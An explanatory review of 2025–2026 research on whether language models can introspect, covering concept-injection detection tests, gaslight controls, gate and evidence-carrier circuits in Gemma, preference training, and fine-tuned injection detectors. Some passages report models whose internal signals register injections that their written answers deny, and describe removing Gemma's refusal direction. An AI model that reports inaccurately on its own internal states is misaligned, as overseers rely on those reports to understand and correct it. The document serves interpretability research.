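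Pearson-Vogel, Kulveit and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, avoid this kind of leakage by injecting a concept earlier in the conversation and switching the injection off before the model reads the question. Their Qwen 32B model denied injections in its written answers, but its internal signals still carried information about which of nine concepts they had injected. With a prompt that accurately explained how introspection in AI models might work, the signals carried 1.05 bits, compared with about 3.17 bits for perfect recovery of nine equally likely concepts. One of the researchers replied to Sridharan that neither a generic yes-bias nor general uncertainty could plausibly produce this result. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the effects of an injection persist, but argue that a concept could remain more probable without the model recognising that anyone had injected it.

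Lederman and Mahowald also devised controls much closer to the detection test than ordinary factual questions. In one, they injected concepts into a model while it read a transcript of another model taking the test, and asked whether the other model had received an injection. The model had no evidence either way. At many layers, it still answered yes about the other model as often as about itself, so reports of detection at those layers are weak evidence of introspection.

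At the more promising layers, the researchers used the same format to ask Qwen whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without injection, it always said no. With injection at one of the most effective settings, it said yes in 16.3% of coherent replies, and when asked whether it felt that it had hands, it said yes 29% of the time. Detection rates at these layers were about 30% to 60%, so the test format may account for a good part of the reported detections, but apparently not all.

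The researchers once took the gap between a model's answers about itself and about another model as evidence of direct access to its own states. They lost confidence in this after finding that the transcript prompt, which asked about the other model, was also much longer. Equally long prompts asking the model about itself produced similarly low detection rates in the early layers. With a short prompt about another model, the rate rose a lot but often stayed significantly below the rate for the model itself. Some of the gap may therefore be real, but it depends heavily on wording.

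Lederman and Mahowald still call this introspection. They compare it to the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account of people. As Lederman and Mahowald read that account, people can detect that something unusual is happening in their minds and then make up what it is. The "yes" in such a report may meet Lindsey's accuracy criterion, but the guess "apple" does not.

### Does the model detect an injection, or just something unusual?

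In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that models can detect injections and ask what the detection consists of. They set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report draws on internal information that can't be recovered from the input. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from a representation of the model's own states, which is close to Lindsey's metacognitive criterion. Using internal states is not enough, because a model uses them for everything. For example, a model that judges a film review to be positive isn't introspecting on its idea of positivity.

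Lindsey's test meets the first condition by design but doesn't establish the second. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length. Such a rule could detect injections reliably without monitoring the model's state as such, although Opus 4.1's results with random vectors rule out length alone as the explanation. Lindsey's design also can't distinguish "someone altered my activations" from "my state is unusual", since both are true on the same trials.

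The "gaslight trials" test whether a model specifically detects changes to its activations or detects anything unusual. These trials inject no concept. The prompt instead begins with about 20 sentences telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must keep bringing it up, followed by the usual explanation of the experiment. A model that specifically detects activation changes should report no injection, while one that detects anything unusual may report one.

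When the models had to choose between "injected" and "not injected", three of them answered "injected" at these rates:

| Model | Control trials | Injection trials | Gaslight trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often for the gaslight prompt as for a real injection. Qwen 2.5 never detected a real injection, so its results are little evidence of what detection consists of. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern most clearly, and they also labelled gaslight trials as injections.

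These models had no correct label for a gaslight trial, so Singh and colleagues added a third option, prompt manipulation. In one version, Llama 70B called real injections "injection" 40.2% of the time and "prompt manipulation" 37.6% of the time, so when it noticed a real injection, it split almost evenly between the two explanations. It called gaslight trials "injection" only 17.3% of the time, but it classified 55% of them as controls, so the lower rate may reflect a less noticeable prompt rather than an ability to tell the two apart.

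Singh and colleagues searched for the layer at which each model detected injections best. In the main version of the test, this was layer 2 of 80 for Llama 70B. An injection that early is similar to changing the words the model reads, so it is unsurprising that the model would confuse it with a prompt manipulation. Opus 4.1 responded best to much later injections and might be better at telling the two apart, but outsiders can't check this.

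Singh and colleagues don't conclude that these models lack introspection, because a model could monitor its own states without knowing whether a disturbance came from the prompt or from a researcher. Passing the three-option test wouldn't establish introspection either, since a model could still be relying on something like the length rule. They would consider the evidence stronger if the internal signal responded to several relevant kinds of abnormality, affected other behaviour such as how much the model hedges, and could be separated from simple cues like vector length.

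The dispute is over whether an anomaly signal represents the model's own state or merely responds to it. There is less disagreement about the mechanism than it may seem, because Lindsey also suspects that it is anomaly detection.

### Shiller's doubts and his reanalysis

In *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, Derek Shiller argues that we shouldn't expect language models to introspect, because their training gives them little reason to develop the ability. They mostly learn to predict text that others wrote, and understanding people helps with that more than understanding themselves. Later training rewards helpful replies and correct solutions, which a model can usually judge by rereading what it has written. Shiller grants that noticing odd combinations of concepts might help a model solve problems, but he argues that it would take several more steps for the model to represent the oddity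 as a fact about itself. He also warns against inferring a general ability from a few tests, because a model might develop a mechanism for detecting one kind of internal state and have no access to the rest.

He adds that even a model that could introspect might not do so in its replies. In most of its training text, "I" refers to someone else, so the model has no obvious reason to connect the word with its own activations. Macar and colleagues report relevant results from changing the format of the dialogue. When they swapped or removed the speakers' roles, Gemma still detected injections, though less often, and produced no false positives. When they turned the exchange into a story, or into a conversation between characters called Alice and Bob, it confabulated. Detection therefore does not depend entirely on the usual assistant role, but it becomes less trustworthy when the model is writing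 a character.

In December 2026, Shiller published *LLM Introspection*, a reanalysis for Eleos AI, an organisation that studies AI welfare. He reran existing versions of the injection test on a wide range of models, examined how a model's view of itself as an AI leads it to deny having mental states, and tested how much of the evidence could be explained without introspection. He found the results "fairly messy" and concluded that these other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection and generally undermine the case for it.

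Shiller's conclusion depends partly on his assumption that training is unlikely to produce introspection. A reader who thinks this is more likely could give more weight to the detections that remain under Lederman and Mahowald's controls. Shiller accepts that definitive conclusions are not yet possible and that only the leading AI companies can directly assess the most plausible candidates for introspection. He puts the burden on researchers with that access to show that their models differ from the open-weight ones. Anthropic could begin by running the gaslight trials on Claude and publishing the logits behind its answers.

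## What inside a model produces a detection

Lindsey did not trace the mechanisms behind his results, but he guessed at the simplest ones that could explain them. For the detection test, he suggested a mechanism that responds when activations depart from what is normal in the context. If normal activations were the same in every context, a single layer could do this with one neuron for each direction in which activations might deviate. The real mechanism must be more complicated, because what is normal depends on the prompt. It may also cover only some directions, since Opus 4.1 noticed some concepts more readily than others. It must have developed for some other purpose, because the models never encountered concept injection in training.

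For the prefill experiment, he suggests that the model checks whether the word on the page matches the one it was preparing. Attention heads compare a "query" from the current token with "keys" from earlier ones. In some heads, the query might represent the actual word and the key the intended one, so a poor match would mark the word as an accident. This check would also be useful in ordinary text, because models benefit from knowing how predictable the writing has been so far.

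Lindsey thinks the most mundane explanation of his results is that the model uses several narrow circuits, some of which reuse mechanisms unrelated to introspection. A general introspective faculty is possible, but his experiments give no evidence for one. Researchers working on open-weight models have mostly pursued his first guess, the anomaly detector.

### Evidence carriers and gates

Besides attention heads, each layer of a model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position separately. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues injected concepts at layer 37 of Gemma 3 27B and looked for the later components that detection depends on. They replaced each component's output with its average output from runs without an injection. Doing this to a whole layer of attention heads made almost no difference. Replacing the output of the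 MLP at layer 45 had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%.

To see what the MLPs were computing, they used transcoders, which are separately trained networks that approximate an MLP as a large set of "features", each responding to a particular kind of input. Two groups of features stood out:

- Gate features push the answer towards "no". Many of them are normally active in or just before negative answers to questions. They are typically most active when there is no injection, and they quieten as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add the vector or subtract it.
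- Evidence carriers are most common just after the injection layer, and they become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some are specific to a concept (features for geological terms respond to "granite"), while others normally respond to interjections and informal transitions in text.

The injected vector activates evidence carriers, which suppress the gates, and the model then stops defaulting to "no". The circuit needs both stages because a single transcoder feature can't respond in the same way to a vector and its opposite. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each covering one direction.

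The causal evidence is strongest for the gates. When Macar and colleagues reset the top 200 gates in injected runs to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection made Gemma report a detection up to 25.1% of the time. The 200 features that push hardest towards "yes" had no meaningful effect, so injection seems to work mainly by weakening the push towards "no". Removing all the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, as the account predicts. Removing only the top-ranked ones reduced detection modestly, as expected if each contributes very little.

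Resetting the gates reduced identification only partly. When the researchers wrote the start of Gemma's reply for it, claiming a detection, Gemma named the right concept 57.7% of the time before the reset and 46.2% after it. Detection works best when the injection is in the middle layers, while identification improves towards the late ones. These results fit Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models can detect an injection without identifying its content.

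It isn't clear whether the circuit contains the metacognitive representation that Lindsey's fourth criterion requires. Many different concepts converge on the same gates, so the circuit does contain the intermediate step that Lindsey had to infer. But a simple detector of unusual activations would also need some intermediate signal. A gate is a feature that favours "no", and it isn't clear that a drop in its activity represents anything about the model's own state. It would help to know whether the same gates become less active when the prompt, rather than an injection, causes the unusual activations. Macar and colleagues conclude that the reports are grounded in internal states "in a nontrivial way", but they find it difficult to separate genuine introspection from simulated introspection, or even to define the difference.

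Attention heads matter more when the model has to say where the injection was. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens in three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, and asked each model to answer with the token's label or "none". The models named the right token in 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing. A set of 32 heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position.

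Zou and colleagues combined the first set's outputs from an injection at one token with the later heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the later heads' token in about 38% to 40% of trials and the first set's token in only 3% to 5%. Resetting the first set also suppressed reports even when the later heads still carried the location, so location information alone is not enough to produce a report. The contrast with Gemma 27B probably comes from the task. In the usual detection test, the vector is also present where the model starts its answer, so no head has to carry it there.

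### What post-training contributes

Gemma's base model reported an injected thought in 42.3% of control trials and about as often in injection trials, so, like Lindsey's base models, it could not distinguish the two. Its main gate also responded much less to injections.

To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example replies. In preference training, it learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the training makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. OLMo's version is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The researchers also trained the supervised model further themselves, using 5,000 preference pairs:

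| Model | Detection rate minus false-positive rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Published model after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Published model after DPO | +9.8 |
| Supervised model, then DPO | +14.4 |
| Supervised model, then more fine-tuning on the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| Supervised model, then DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Supervised model, then DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

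Training on the preferred replies alone did not help, so the comparison between better and worse replies seems to matter. Each domain in the preference data was enough by itself to produce some ability to detect injected concepts, and no single domain was necessary.

The effect is small, however. The published DPO model both detected and named the concept in only 3.5% of injected trials, and much of its improvement came from no longer making false claims. The change of sign could also have a less interesting explanation. If preference training turns a lean towards "yes" into a firm "no", an injection that only makes the model less sure of its answer would reduce claims of detection before training and increase them afterwards. Macar and colleagues did not establish how preference training produces the change.

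Post-training also teaches models to refuse some requests, and this seems to stop them from reporting some of the injections they detect. Refusal depends largely on one direction in the residual stream, so the researchers removed that direction from Gemma. At injection strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and detection with correct identification rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the unmodified Gemma does much better at strength 4, where it detects about 39% of injections with no false positives. The main gate behaved much as before, so the gates aren't simply part of the refusal mechanism.

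The bias vector is better evidence that Gemma registers injections it doesn't report. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it to the output of one MLP on every trial, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On 100 concepts not used in training, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and detection with correct identification by 54.7, with no false positives. Since the vector is identical in injected and control trials, it can't carry information about which is which, so the rest of Gemma must already have been computing that. Gemma may use a slightly different circuit when the vector is added, though, because the main gate then contributed less and other late features contributed more.

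### A signal that Qwen does not report

Pearson-Vogel, Kulveit and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B without training it. They switched the injection off before asking about it, so the model could only draw on what its attention heads retrieved from earlier in the conversation. With a plain question, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When they added a passage explaining how a model could access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%.

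Pearson-Vogel, Kulveit and colleagues also used the logit lens, which takes the model's last step, turning a vector into scores for possible next tokens, and applies it to vectors from earlier layers. Under injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise at about layer 48 of 64, approached 100% near layer 60 and fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The fall might occur because post-training taught the model to deny such abilities, or because the model falls back on "no" when a question is unfamiliar. The researchers didn't test these explanations. They consider Gemma's gates a plausible counterpart but haven't checked whether Qwen has them.

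The size of the effect depends heavily on the prompt. The researchers tried 24 combinations of wording and background text and measured average accuracy on injected and control trials, where chance is 50%. When the prompt accurately described the injection, accuracy ranged from 42% to 70%, depending on the background text. The best combination reached 84% and put meaningless text before a vague question about whether any concept seemed salient. That question is easier because an active concept could produce a "yes" without the model recognising any intervention. A prompt that wrongly said the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights worked about as well as the accurate one, so Qwen apparently couldn't tell what kind of change they had made. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative passage reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

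Some of the shift in Qwen may also come from general uncertainty. Injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, compared with up to 39.1 points on the injection question. The researchers claim that Qwen can report interventions under some prompts, but they don't claim that it monitors its own states.

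### Training a model to detect injections

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open-weight models on 500 concepts to say whether a concept had been injected and to name it. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, went from 7.9% detection to 95.5% and named 71.2% of the concepts. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, reached 43.3%. In this test, no model reported an injection when there was none.

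These detectors are quite specialised. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa made concept vectors by other methods, Gemma 2 9B detected at least 64% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors and at most 9% of those that did not. This narrowness comes partly from the training, which included random vectors as examples to reject. Detection didn't help models resist injections. All five models they tested on factual questions became easier to steer towards wrong answers.

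Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained small Llama models to pick which of ten sentences contained the injection, a task on which guessing gives 10% accuracy. Averaged over layers and strengths, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. The gains were smaller in the 3-billion model (14.4% to 34.7%) and the 8-billion model (16.8% to 28.3%). They also report that the training carried over to judging which of two sentences had the stronger injection. On that task, the smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, though it reached 100% at its best settings.

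A trained detector shows that the activations contain enough information to reveal an injection and that a model can learn to use it, but it is weak evidence that the model used this information before training. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* quotes Lindsey as saying that the interesting thing about his result is that it "emerged without training", which neither fine-tuning study can reproduce. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that Gemma transformed injected vectors in a similar way before fine-tuning, but the resulting signal didn't trigger a report in the trained model. They infer that training redirected an existing computation. The bias vector supports a stronger conclusion about untrained models because it changes the model so little.

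Training can also produce accurate reports that don't depend on the state they describe. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report the activation of a single neuron. Ordinary fine-tuning gave accurate reports on normal text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to estimate the value from other cues. Including such replacements in training largely fixed this.

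Even then, the attention heads that carried natural values only partly overlapped with those that carried replaced values. This result from Tang and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that a model that detects injections can report its ordinary states equally well.

### Which states Claude can report

Anthropic's work on the global workspace deals with ordinary states as well as injected ones. The word patterns in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* come from a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it measures how a small change in the residual stream, h, affects the final layer's residual stream at the same and later tokens, and averages over 1,000 prompts:

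J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

Combining J with the weights that turn the final vector into token scores gives the pattern for each word. Only a few dozen of these patterns are strongly active at a time. Anthropic uses the term "J-space" for the states they can form together.

The researchers made concept vectors with Lindsey's "Tell me about" procedure and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They then asked Claude to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and swapped that item for another inside the model. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

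The researchers found the same contrast when they repeated the injection test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude named the concept in most trials when they injected the word's own pattern over the user's message, and nearly as often when they injected the J-space part. It rarely named the concept when they injected the remainder, even at several times the strength. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, the remainder's effect nearly disappeared.

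Claude can therefore use information that it cannot report. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude reads a passage in Spanish while the researchers replace "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, Claude answers French, but it can still continue the passage in fluent Spanish. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists known for their work on the global workspace theory of consciousness, see close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace. They urge caution, however, because the model has no body or lasting memory of events and its sense of self differs from a human's.

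The Sonnet 4.5 test measures only identification, because the researchers supplied the start of the reply, in which Claude claims to have detected a thought. The test therefore gives no detection rate to compare with Opus 4.1's 20%, and it doesn't show whether the other 93% or so of a concept vector helps a model detect an injection that it can't name. Without an injection, Claude's most likely answer was "elephant", and the pattern for "elephant" was already active while Claude read the question, so this kind of wrong guess may still come from something inside the model.

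*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) repeats this version of the test on Mamba-3 and Nemotron, which carry information forward in a running internal state. The claim of detection was again supplied, and the injected word was Mamba-3's top prediction for 49 of 101 words and Nemotron's for 93 of 99.
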